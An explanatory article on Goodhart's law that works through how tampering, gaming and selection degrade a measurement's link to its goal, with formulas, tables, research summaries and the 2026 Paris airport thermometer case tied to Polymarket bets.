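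In a simplified case, a person starts from zero and needs Z = 10 at every test. Each unit of Z takes 3 units of effort to gain honestly or 1 to gain by gaming, and a fifth of the attribute fades between tests. Gaming takes 10 units of effort per test. Honest improvement takes 30 for the first test but only 6 for each later one, because the person has to replace just two units of the attribute. The totals are equal after six tests, and honest improvement takes less total effort from then on. Huang and colleagues find a sequence of gradually harder tests that makes honest improvement the better choice in the long run. They also show that badly chosen tests can let completely unqualified people reach very high levels by gaming alone.

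Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, study which features a rule should use. In their loan example, income affects whether an applicant repays, while education is correlated with repayment only because both depend on socioeconomic status. A bank that uses education encourages applicants to spend effort on something that doesn't help them repay. If it uses only income and sets a demanding threshold, some applicants it would have rejected will raise their incomes and become able to repay. Góis and colleagues prove that such a rule can make no errors after people adapt, if a large enough rise in the causal features guarantees repayment and everyone who needs such a rise can achieve it. Those are strong conditions, and the paper's experiments use synthetic data.

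Sorting the features in advance isn't always possible. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) considers people whose true qualification depends on their mix of genuine improvement and gaming, while the classifier receives only the features they report. In the paper's linear model, at least one classifier labels everyone correctly and also leads everyone who can improve to become qualified.

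*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) avoids sorting the features by assuming that the original relationship between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features. In simulated responses based on census data about income, an ordinary classifier led 4,091 people to change their features, and 1,330 of them improved. A classifier that anticipates improvement led 2,640 people to change, and 2,310 of them improved.

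Those counts depend on the assumption that the old relationship between feature and outcome still holds, because the simulation draws each new outcome from it. The assumption is reasonable if the feature causes the outcome and nothing else connects them. But it fails if the feature is a measurement and someone sets the reading. The simulation would give a child who warms a thermometer on a lamp a real chance of developing a fever. Shrivastava and colleagues leave causal models that separate gaming from improvement to future work.

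### Prediction and change are separate questions

One can ask of any interference whether the reading still predicts the goal, and also whether the goal has changed. The school shows that neither answer determines the other:

| What someone does | Children with a fever | Chance of fever after a high reading | Chance of fever after a low reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Holds every thermometer against a lamp | 10% | 10% | no low readings |
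| Records each child's true state by hand | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Gives the medicine | 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Gives the medicine and uses the lamp | 5% | 5% | no low readings |

The handwritten record is the best predictor in the table, but it doesn't cure anyone. Giving the medicine and using the lamp halves the number of fevers, but the readings then can't be used to tell who still has one. A headteacher deciding which children to send home should use the last two columns. Comparing the percentages in the first column shows whether the medicine works.

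Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, criticise earlier work for conflating the fact that outcomes can change with the wish that they improve. They prove that if a rule uses only features that cause the outcome, and these are independent of the outcome's unobserved causes, the relationship between features and outcome stays the same however people respond, even if their responses make outcomes worse. If the rule uses only features that don't affect the outcome, the relationship shifts, because people change their features but their outcomes stay the same.

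In one of their experiments, a more accurate classifier led to worse outcomes. They took a public dataset on spam, simulated how users would respond to a classifier, and made one causal feature helpful within its usual range but harmful beyond it. A standard classifier that ignored strategic responses was 75.4% accurate. One that anticipated gaming but assumed that outcomes couldn't change was 84.0% accurate, but it turned 7.2% of cases from good outcomes into bad ones. A third classifier, which allowed for changes in the outcome, was 92.4% accurate and improved outcomes slightly overall.

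Yan and colleagues identify when an institution has to choose between predicting the goal and improving it. If every feature is a direct or indirect cause of the goal, and there are no hidden common causes, one rule is best for both. Measurements create the conflict because they help predict the part of the goal that its known causes don't explain, but rewarding them can draw effort away from the goal. The conflict is therefore small when the known causes explain almost everything, or when the easiest way to raise the measurement is to raise the goal.

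## How much correlation survives partial intervention

If a lamp makes every thermometer read high, a high reading is worthless. Most tampering is less thorough. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that a teacher who changes pupils' scores makes them useless as a measure of learning, or less useful if she changes only some, but they don't work out how much less useful.

Take the school where 10% of the children have a fever. Suppose that lamps force a randomly chosen share of the readings high, while the other thermometers keep their usual error rates. On average, the results are:

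| Share forced high | High readings per 1,000 children | High readings from feverish children | P(fever given high) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 140 | 95 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 226 | 95.5 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 312 | 96 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 570 | 97.5 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | undefined |

In the second row, the lamps force 100 high readings, only 10 of which come from feverish children. The other 900 thermometers produce 126 high readings, 85.5 of them from feverish children. Tampering with a tenth of the thermometers therefore cuts the chance of fever after a high reading from 68% to 42%. The drop is large because high readings are normally rare, so there are almost as many forced ones as unforced ones.

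Low readings remain as reliable as before because the lamps never produce them. The chance of fever after a low reading stays at 0.6% as long as any low readings remain.

### Hard and soft interventions

Researchers divide interventions into hard and soft, but they disagree about where to draw the line. In *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*, Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2019) call an intervention hard if it removes every influence on a variable and forces a new value or distribution on it. In a soft intervention, the variable's original causes still influence it. A researcher can often assign people an amount of alcohol regardless of what else affects their drinking, which is a hard intervention. Nobody can remove all the other causes of a person's blood pressure, so an intervention on blood pressure has to be soft. In *Generative Intervention Models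 for Causal Perturbation Modeling*, Schneider, Lorch and colleagues (2025) classify knocking a gene out completely as hard and silencing it as soft.

Other papers define "hard" and "soft" differently. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) uses "soft" for an intervention that draws a variable's value at random, independently of everything else in the model. Ghassami and colleagues would call that hard. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) uses "hard" only for fixing a variable at a constant. In that paper, a soft intervention replaces the variable's equation with any function that adds no new causes, so hard interventions are a special case of soft ones. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), a soft intervention may also add new causes.

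The choice of definition affects the conclusions. Replacing every reading with a random number reduces the correlation with the goal to zero, yet some of these authors would call that intervention soft. The rest of this section uses "hard" and "soft" as Ghassami and colleagues define them.

A hard intervention need not be large. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) calls a hard intervention "strong" when its effect is large enough, compared with the noise, for a statistical test to detect. Replacing every reading with a random draw from the usual distribution is completely hard, but the distribution of readings stays the same. Adding ten degrees to every reading is a soft intervention that is easy to notice.

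Repeated interventions also combine differently depending on whether they set a reading or shift it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes replacing a variable's mechanism from transforming the existing one. If two people in turn set the same thermometer to a number, the second setting replaces the first, but if each adds a degree to whatever it would have shown, the reading is two degrees too high.

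Replacing a random share of the readings is a hard intervention on the readings replaced but a soft one on the school as a whole, because feverish children still have higher readings on average. *Causal Bandits with General Causal Models and Interventions* (2024) indexes the degree of a soft intervention by a number, where zero means no interference. The share p, the strength b and the share k below play the same role. Their formulas are derived from the standard example, M = G + N, rather than from data on real thermometers or schools, and they take the size of the interference as given.

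### Replacing some of the readings

Suppose someone replaces a random share p of the readings with a fixed value c. Let R be 1 for a replaced reading and 0 for a genuine one, and let R be independent of both the goal and the error. The new reading is

M′ = (1 − R)M + Rc

The replaced readings are all the same, so they contribute nothing to the covariance with the goal. The covariance therefore falls to 1 − p times its old value.

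The variance of the readings changes for two reasons. Fewer readings vary, which reduces it. But the replaced readings may also sit far from the others, which increases it. If σ is the standard deviation of the genuine readings and c lies d of these standard deviations from their mean, the two parts add up to

Var(M′) = (1 − p)σ² + p(1 − p)d²σ² = (1 − p)(1 + pd²)σ²

Dividing the new covariance by the new standard deviations gives

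new correlation = old correlation × √((1 − p) / (1 + pd²))

This derivation uses only means, variances and covariances, so it doesn't require normal distributions. We can check it with the school example. With low coded as 0 and high as 1, the genuine readings have a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.347, so a high reading is 2.48 standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.75, and 0.75 times 0.78 is 0.58, which matches the figure from counting the children.

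If the replacements are instead independent draws from the natural distribution of readings, the covariance still falls to 1 − p times its old value, but the variance doesn't change. Then

new correlation = old correlation × (1 − p)

For the standard example, where the correlation starts at 0.89, the two formulas give:

| Share replaced | By the mean (d = 0) | By a value 2 standard deviations away | By a value 5 standard deviations away | By random natural draws |
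|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 100% | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0 |

The correlation depends on both how many readings the agent replaces and what it replaces them with. If the agent sets the replaced readings to a fixed value d standard deviations from the mean, the correlation halves when the share replaced reaches 3 / (4 + d²). That share is 75% if the fixed value is the mean, but only about 10% if it is five standard deviations away. If the agent instead uses random draws from the readings' natural distribution, the share is 50%.

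Some scientists mix genuine and forced values on purpose. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas, 2021) describes a method from gene research that pools ordinary observations with data from an experiment and computes a single correlation from the pool. The paper uses the method to look for causal paths between variables. An inspector with a partly forged register computes the same kind of correlation, but she doesn't know which entries are forged. Even if the forged entries are all the same, the pooled correlation is defined as long as some genuine entries remain, because those still vary.

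These formulas fail if the tamperer chooses which readings to replace based on the goal's value, like the teacher who raised only the failing marks. They also describe the correlation across all readings, and it can fall much further among the highest ones.

### Pushing every reading

A push adds an amount S to each reading without removing its dependence on the goal:

M′ = G + N + S

The simplest intervention, which Schneider and colleagues call a shift intervention, pushes the proxy by the same amount in every case. Like the nursery radiator, it leaves the correlation with the goal at 0.89 but makes estimates of the goal wrong by a constant amount. If the push adds 1, a thermometer that reads 2 would have read 1 without it, so the expected goal is 0.8, not 1.6.

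Suppose the push varies from case to case, independently of the goal and the error, with variance s². The covariance between goal and reading is still 1, but the variance of the reading rises to 1.25 + s², so

correlation = 1 / √(1.25 + s²)

With s² = 1, the correlation falls from 0.89 to 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. The average push doesn't appear in the formula. If a clerk tosses a coin for each child and adds a degree for heads or subtracts one for tails, the correlation falls to 0.67 but the average reading stays the same. If a second clerk does the same with another coin, the variances of the two pushes add, and the correlation falls to 0.55.

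### Pushing against the goal

A push can also depend on the goal. Suppose a teacher knows exactly what each pupil knows and wants the class to look more equal. For every mark by which a pupil's knowledge falls short of the average, she adds b marks to the exam result. For every mark by which it exceeds the average, she takes b marks off. The push is −bG, so

M = (1 − b)G + N

The covariance with the goal is 1 − b and the variance of the marks is (1 − b)² + 0.25, which gives

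correlation = (1 − b) / √((1 − b)² + 0.25)

| Strength b | Marks in the register | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2G + N | 0.97 |
| 0 | G + N | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5G + N | 0.71 |
| 1 | N | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5G + N | −0.71 |
| 2 | −G + N | −0.89 |

At b = 1 the teacher cancels every real difference between the pupils, so the marks consist only of exam error and are independent of knowledge. Above b = 1 she overcompensates, and weaker pupils tend to get higher marks. In the first row b is negative, so she exaggerates the differences in knowledge but not the exam error. The altered marks therefore measure knowledge better than the honest ones.

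Knowledge affects the mark through both the exam and the teacher, and when b = 1 the two effects cancel. This is a problem for methods that infer causal structure from data, because they usually assume that effects don't cancel like this, an assumption known as faithfulness. Waldorp and colleagues note that violations have measure zero, which means roughly that coefficients chosen at random would almost never cancel exactly. But a teacher who wants the marks to carry no information about knowledge would choose b = 1 deliberately.

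### Closing part of the gap to a target

A thermometer doesn't jump to the temperature of a lamp as soon as someone holds it there. It warms up gradually, closing a growing share k of the gap between its old reading and the lamp's temperature, T:

M′ = M + k(T − M) = (1 − k)M + kT

If it closes half of the remaining gap every ten seconds, k is 0.5 after ten seconds and 0.9 after about 33.

As long as k is less than 1, this only moves the readings towards T and shrinks the differences between them. Their order stays the same, and the correlation stays at 0.89 even at k = 0.99. Anyone who knows k and T can calculate the original readings from the new ones. At k = 1, every thermometer shows T and the correlation is undefined.

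An abrupt change of this sort requires an instrument that can distinguish arbitrarily small differences. A real display adds some error of its own after the lamp has done its work. If this later error is independent of everything else and has variance 0.1, then

correlation = (1 − k) / √(1.25(1 − k)² + 0.1)

| Share of the gap closed, k | Correlation without later error | Correlation with later error |
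|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 1 | undefined | 0 |

The lamp shrinks the differences between the children but not the display's error. At k = 0.9, a one-degree difference between two original readings shrinks to 0.1 degrees, while the display's error has a standard deviation of about 0.32 degrees. Knowing k and T no longer helps much, because calculating the original reading from the displayed one multiplies the display's error by ten.

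The same push towards a target can therefore be harmless or ruinous to the correlation, depending on what happens to the reading afterwards.

### Correlation, calibration and information

Adding the same amount to every measurement doesn't change its correlation with the goal, but it misleads anyone who relies on the old scale. There is therefore more than one way to judge how good the measurement still is, and three quantities are useful.

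Calibration is the third measure, besides correlation and mutual information. A user's rule for estimating the goal from a reading is calibrated if, among all cases with a given reading, the average goal value equals the rule's estimate. In the standard example, the calibrated estimate is 0.8 times the reading. Unlike calibration, mutual information doesn't depend on the user's rule. It measures how much someone could learn about the goal from the reading if she knew exactly how the readings arise, including any tampering.

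When goal and reading are jointly normal, the correlation ρ determines the mutual information:

information = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

The table applies this to several of the interventions above, assuming any random push is normally distributed with mean zero. In every row, the old rule gives an estimate of 1.6 for a reading of 2.

| Interference | Correlation | Information in bits | Average goal behind a reading of 2 |
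|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| Constant push of 1 | 0.89 | 1.16 | 0.8 |
| Half of the gap to a target of 4 closed, no later error | 0.89 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Independent push with variance 1 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.9 |
| Push against the goal, b = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Push against the goal, b = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push against the goal, b = 1.5 | −0.71 | 0.50 | −2 |

In the second and third rows, the correlation and the information are intact, but the old rule is badly wrong, which matters whenever someone acts on a fixed threshold. A clinic that gives medicine to everyone whose reading is above 2 will normally treat about 4% of patients. After a constant push of 1, it will treat about 19%, although nobody is sicker and the readings still rank the patients as well as before.

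The rows for b = 0.5 and b = 1.5 contain the same amount of information, but the old rule now gets the direction wrong at b = 1.5. An inspector who doesn't know what the teacher did will be somewhat too cautious about good pupils when b = 0.5 and will mistake weak pupils for good ones when b = 1.5.

A rule can also be calibrated but useless. If someone sets every reading to 0, the old rule gives everyone an estimate of 0. This matches the average value of the goal, but it can't be used to tell who is ill.

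Users can often repair the calibration by fitting a new rule to a sample of cases in which they know the goal's true value. After a constant push, subtracting the push restores the original reading. After an independent push with variance 1, the calibrated rule is 0.44 times the reading, and its estimates are again right on average. But the variance of the goal among cases with the same reading rises from 0.2 to 0.56, and no rule based on the reading alone can reduce it.

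### Marked and unmarked replacements

Replacing readings removes information differently from shifting them. When an agent replaces some readings, the amount of information left depends on whether the user can tell which ones are genuine.

Suppose the tamperer chooses the readings at random and someone marks each replaced one. The user then sees both the reading M′ and the mark R. The mark alone carries no information about the goal, because the choice was random. A replaced reading carries none either, because its value has nothing to do with the goal. A genuine reading carries as much as ever. Averaging over the two kinds gives

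I(G; M′, R) = (1 − p) × I(G; M)

where I stands for mutual information. So exactly a share 1 − p of the information remains.

If nobody marks the replaced readings, the user sees M′ alone. Leaving out the mark can't add information, so

I(G; M′) ≤ (1 − p) × I(G; M)

In the school, the gap between the two cases is considerable:

| Share forced high | Information if marked, in bits | Information if unmarked, in bits |
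|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Forcing 10% of the thermometers to read high destroys 10% of the information if the nurse knows which ones to ignore, and about 30% if she doesn't. The additional loss occurs because she can't tell genuine high readings from forced ones.

Replacing readings on a continuous scale with a fixed value can lower the correlation much more than the information. Suppose someone replaces 10% of the readings in the standard example with a value five standard deviations above the mean. The correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.45. But genuine readings almost never equal that exact value, so the user can identify all the forged ones, and the information falls only from 1.16 to 1.04 bits. If she discards the forged readings, the correlation among the rest returns to 0.89.

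Random draws from the natural distribution are the opposite case. Replacing 10% of the readings with them lowers the correlation only to 0.80, but the forgeries look like ordinary readings, so they can't be identified and discarded. The readings retain at most 1.04 bits of information about the goal, by the inequality above, and at least 0.75 bits, because −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) is a lower limit for a normally distributed goal even when the goal and readings are not jointly normal. The calibration also shifts, because every reading now has a 10% chance of being forged, whatever its value. A reading of 2 therefore implies an expected goal of 1.44 instead of 1.6.

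Both information results require the tamperer to pick at random which readings to replace. The teacher who changed the two failing marks out of five to 80s replaced 40% of the marks, yet 83% of the information remained, above the 60% limit for random replacement.

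## What a little tampering does to the highest readings

People often act only on the highest readings. A clinic treats the patients with the highest temperatures, and a university admits the applicants with the best marks. Tampering with a few readings can make the highest ones unreliable even if the readings as a whole still correlate well with the goal.

In the standard example, M = G + N, suppose someone replaces a random 1% of the readings with 3.69, which is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. By the formula for partly replaced readings, the correlation falls only from 0.89 to 0.85, a drop most auditors would accept.

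Now take only the readings more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. Out of 100,000 readings, 99,000 are genuine, and about 134 of those are this high. So are all 1,000 forged ones. A genuine reading has a 0.00135 chance of being this high and a forged one is certain to be, so Bayes' rule gives

P(forged | high) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00135) ≈ 88%

The genuine readings in this group average 3.67. The expected goal is 0.8 times a genuine reading, so the average goal behind them is 2.94. The tamperer chose at random which readings to forge, so the average goal behind the forged ones is 0. For the whole group,

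average goal = 0.12 × 2.94 + 0.88 × 0 ≈ 0.35

As with the lamps in the school, the damage is large because genuine readings this high are rare. Forging about one reading in 740 is enough to make half of this group false.

The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, given in standard deviations above the mean. The mean and standard deviation are those of the honest readings, and each correlation is calculated from only the readings above the threshold.

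| Threshold | Share forged | Average goal, honest readings | Average goal, 1% forged | Correlation, honest readings | Correlation, 1% forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 6% | 1.36 | 1.28 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 31% | 2.12 | 1.47 | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| 2.5 | 62% | 2.52 | 0.96 | 0.51 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 88% | 2.94 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 3.5 | 0% | 3.36 | 3.36 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

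With honest readings, a stricter threshold always finds cases with a higher average goal. With 1% forged, being stricter helps only up to about 1.7 standard deviations, where the average goal peaks at 1.54. After that it makes things worse, until the threshold passes the forged value and every forgery drops out. (A tamperer who knew about the higher threshold would presumably forge higher readings.)

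The correlations are negative because the forged readings are higher than most of the genuine ones in the group, but the cases behind them are ordinary. An inspector who ranked the cases above 2 standard deviations by their readings would put most of the ordinary cases first. At a threshold of 3, the correlation is close to zero only because the genuine readings there average 3.28 standard deviations, almost the same as the forged ones.

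### When selection alone does the damage

Selection can also weaken the link between goal and measure among the highest readings without any tampering. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between the two within the top share of readings changes as that share shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to about zero, so that pushing for still higher readings is useless, and strong if it becomes negative. In most of their results the error is independent of the goal.

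The effect of tampering depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values shrinks. A normal distribution has a thin tail, while a power law has a thick one. Under a power law, doubling a large value always divides the chance of exceeding it by the same number.

| Goal | Error | What happens among the highest readings |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls towards zero, but very slowly |
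| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Above some threshold the correlation is exactly zero and the average goal stops rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The correlation turns negative; the average goal rises, then falls back to the overall average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | The correlation turns negative |

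The standard example belongs in the first row. Its correlation falls very slowly and is still about 0.35 among the top millionth of honest readings.

A thick-tailed error makes the correlation negative even though the error is unrelated to the goal. Suppose the error follows a power law with a decay power of 3.5. Errors above a large value x then exceed it by two thirds of x on average. Let the threshold be 10. A case with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass the threshold, overshoots by 6 on average, and so has an average reading of 16. A case with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, overshoots by 6.7 on average, and so has an average reading of 16.7. The worse case has the higher average reading because it needs a larger error to pass, and with this kind of error, the average overshoot grows with the size of the error needed.

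El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from the thick-tailed cases. If the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a share of cases smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That share is just under half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't apply to the honest readings in the standard example, where the tails aren't thick and the top 1% are excellent.

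El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much the content changes what users want. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while another setting would have scored 56,539 on the goal. They acknowledge that this is a toy model, but it shows the same pattern as the table of forged readings, with a fairly high overall correlation even though the top-scoring choice does very badly on the goal.

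### Strong, weak and benign cases

A correlation near zero doesn't reveal whether the selected cases are any good. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* therefore also tracks the average goal among readings above a threshold, as the threshold rises towards the highest possible reading:

- No Goodhart effect: the correlation stays positive and the average goal approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation goes to zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum.
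- Weak: the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the average goal falls to its minimum.

The two papers define "strong" differently. With a uniform goal and a power-law error, the goal and the proxy are negatively correlated among the highest readings, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the case strong. But the average goal among those readings falls only to the overall average, so the case is weak under the later definitions.

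*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives a case that is strong in the later sense, in which the goal can't be negative and the error tends to be large when the goal is small. High readings then come mostly from large errors, which occur mostly when the goal is near zero. Surprisingly, giving the error a thinner tail makes this worse, because large errors become so unlikely that only a goal extremely close to zero can produce them.

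In the standard example, honest readings are benign. Readings with 1% forged are formally benign too, because a high enough threshold excludes every forgery. But what happens at 3.5 standard deviations doesn't help someone who selects at 3. At thresholds just below the forged value, the example looks like the weak case, since the average goal drops back towards the population average.

A small change makes it weak in the formal sense too. If the tamperer replaces 1% of the readings with random draws from a normal distribution twice as wide as the natural one, the readings' overall correlation with the goal is 0.87. Forgeries make up 33% of the readings above 3 standard deviations, 88% of those above 4 and more than 99% of those above 5. The average goal in these groups falls from 1.96 to 0.46 to 0.02, and approaches zero as the threshold rises further.

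The average goal falls no lower than zero because the tamperer picked the cases at random. If she instead gave a reading of 3.69 to the 1% of cases with the lowest goals, the average goal among cases with readings above 3 standard deviations would be about −2.0. A teacher who raises only the worst pupils' marks does something similar.

The theorems about independent errors don't cover any of these forgeries, because the error in a forged reading depends on the goal. If a reading is forged to 3.69, its error is 3.69 − G, which is larger when the goal value G is lower.

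### The Paris thermometer

In April 2026, a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport showed two sudden rises in the evening. Both coincided with winning bets on Polymarket, a platform where people bet on future events. Polymarket used the readings from this one station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris.

The reports disagree on the details, but the most reliable figures are in *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times that used data from the station itself. The temperature reading rose unexpectedly by 4°C on 6 April and by 5°C on 15 April, and each rise set the day's high. On the 15th, the reading had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to fall, but in the evening it climbed from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

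*Anchetă în Franța*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays The New York Times and gives the 15 April peak as 22.2°C. All its figures are whole degrees Fahrenheit converted to Celsius, so rounding probably explains the difference from other reports. Antena 3 gives the earlier peak as 21.1°C, while Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) gives 22.5°C, higher than the other reports. Euronews (2026) dates the second rise to 19 April, but that is the day Polymarket changed the station it used.

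No neighbouring station recorded a matching rise on either day, according to Ta Nea. This is the strongest public evidence against a natural cause, because warm air over Paris would have affected the other thermometers. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali, who reported the anomaly to the French weather service, Météo-France, told Bloomberg that humidity at the station plunged at about the same time as the second rise. That fits a heater, because warming air lowers its relative humidity. But a real gust of warm, dry air would have done the same, so this evidence is weaker.

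The bets were also suspicious. Antena 3's *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo*, citing the Italian newspaper Il Messaggero, reports that just before six in the evening on 6 April, the market gave a 95% chance that 18°C would remain the day's maximum. A two-day-old account then won $14,000 on a stake of a few dozen dollars. On 15 April, one trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the maximum. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double the usual.

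Météo-France examined the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings on one of its instruments and on the sensor data. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, had at first suspected sensor drift or a maintenance problem, one of its administrators says in Newswav.

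The most famous detail of the case, a hairdryer, comes from speculation on Infoclimat's forum. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) note in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that nobody had confirmed the cause. Someone could certainly have got close enough, since Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) describes a fence one metre high beside a public road, with no camera pointing at the station.

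Tampering therefore remains an allegation, though a well-supported one. Clubic wrote in late April that police had arrested nobody, and no report of an arrest, charge or ruling seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Polymarket is in a separate dispute over whether it may operate in France, but that does not settle what happened to the thermometer. The gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block the site in July (Mamudi, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*, 2026), and Polymarket said in August that it had gone to court over the order (24matins, *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer*, 2026).

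### Maximum, mean and threshold

Twelve minutes is 0.8% of a day, close to the 1% of forged readings in the worked example. The daily maximum is also the most extreme selection possible, since it keeps only the highest reading. The station produces a reading every minute, according to Zonebourse's *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d’un scandale crypto*, so one reading out of 1,440 decided the bet.

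On 15 April the rise moved the maximum from 18.8°C to 21.9°C, an increase of 3.1 degrees. Its effect on the mean of the day's readings was tiny. Even if the sensor had been a full five degrees too warm for all 12 minutes,

change in mean = 5 × 12 / 1,440 ≈ 0.04°C

The true figure for those 12 minutes is lower, because the temperature took that long to climb. The sensor also needed time to cool, and Antena 3's figures suggest the episode lasted up to an hour. But even six degrees for a full hour would add only 0.25°C to the day's mean.

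This holds for a mean over all the day's readings. Some daily means are instead the midpoint between the maximum and the minimum, and such a mean would have risen by half as much as the maximum, or about 1.6 degrees. The station's climate sheet, data.gouv.fr's *Fiche climatologique*, lists an average April maximum of 15.8°C, a minimum of 6.7°C and a mean of 11.2°C, which is almost exactly the midpoint. Anyone writing a contract on "the mean temperature" should check which mean it is.

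Each contract also covered a particular whole degree, so a small change in the reading could completely change who got paid. Moving the maximum by 3.1 degrees is certain to change the winning degree, while moving the mean by 0.04 degrees changes it only if the true mean lies within 0.04 degrees of a boundary, or about one day in 24. Averaging doesn't remove the incentive to tamper on that day, because a gambler who watches the mean all day will know when a small change is enough.

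To raise the daily mean by one degree, someone would have to keep the sensor five degrees too warm for almost five hours, or 120 degrees too warm for 12 minutes. Either would be hard to do unnoticed beside an airport road.

The mean can't replace the maximum when peak heat matters, as it does for a heat warning. One compromise is to use the highest hourly mean. Five extra degrees for 12 minutes add one degree to an hourly mean. On 15 April, this would have raised an evening hour from about 16.9°C to 17.9°C, probably still below the warmest hour of the afternoon. If the extra five degrees had lasted half an hour, the evening hour would have been the warmest, at 19.4°C. Hourly medians are more robust because a spike that lasts less than half the hour doesn't affect them.

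The same arithmetic applies across stations. On 6 April, according to Zonebourse, the Charles de Gaulle sensor reached about 22°C while the surrounding stations stayed around 18°C. For that sensor and two of its neighbours, the maximum reading is 22°C, the mean is 19.3°C and the median is 18°C. Heating the one sensor further would raise the mean but not the median.

Polymarket did neither. It replaced Charles de Gaulle with a single station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, and critics quoted by Clubic and Ta Nea objected that the bets still depended on one source. Carter (2026), in *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation*, reports that in August Polymarket did adopt a time-weighted average price for its bets on seven cryptocurrencies, to make the result harder to manipulate.

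Averaging helps only if each extra reading takes extra work to falsify. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), American gamblers in the 1920s offered government weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures printed in newspapers. An official who would change one entry for that money can change all 24, and then the mean is no safer than the maximum.

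## What limits how far an agent pushes a measurement

Most people who want a higher reading have to work for it, and they stop when a further rise isn't worth the effort. This limits how far the reading can drift from the goal. The limit is weaker when a larger change takes little extra work, as when a bribed official can change 24 entries in a weather log almost as easily as one. A designer can add a second limit by keeping an agent close to the behaviour under which the proxy is known to track the goal.

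### Stakes and gaming ability

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model people who differ in their natural actions and their gaming ability. A person's natural action is what she would do if nobody judged her by it. Her gaming ability determines how much effort it takes to raise the action above that level. An observer sees only the action, which may be high for either reason. Frankel and Kartik show that as the stakes rise, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

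The standard example can serve as a simple version. Let the natural action be an honest reading, G + N. A person with gaming ability a can push her reading up by b with an effort of b² / (2a), and each unit of the reading is worth s to her, where s stands for the stakes. She chooses b to maximise

s × b − b² / (2a)

A little more pushing brings a benefit at the rate s and takes effort at the rate b / a. She stops when the two are equal:

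b = s × a

If everyone has the same gaming ability, gaming shifts every score by the same amount, which leaves the correlation at 0.89. The harm comes from differences in gaming, as when some pupils have a tutor who drills them for the exam and others don't.

Suppose half the people have an ability of 0.5 and half an ability of 1.5, independently of the goal and the error. Ability then has variance 0.25, so the pushes have variance 0.25s², and the formula for independent pushes gives

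correlation with the goal = 1 / √(1.25 + 0.25s²)

| Stakes | Correlation of reading with goal | Correlation of reading with gaming ability | Average effort spent on gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
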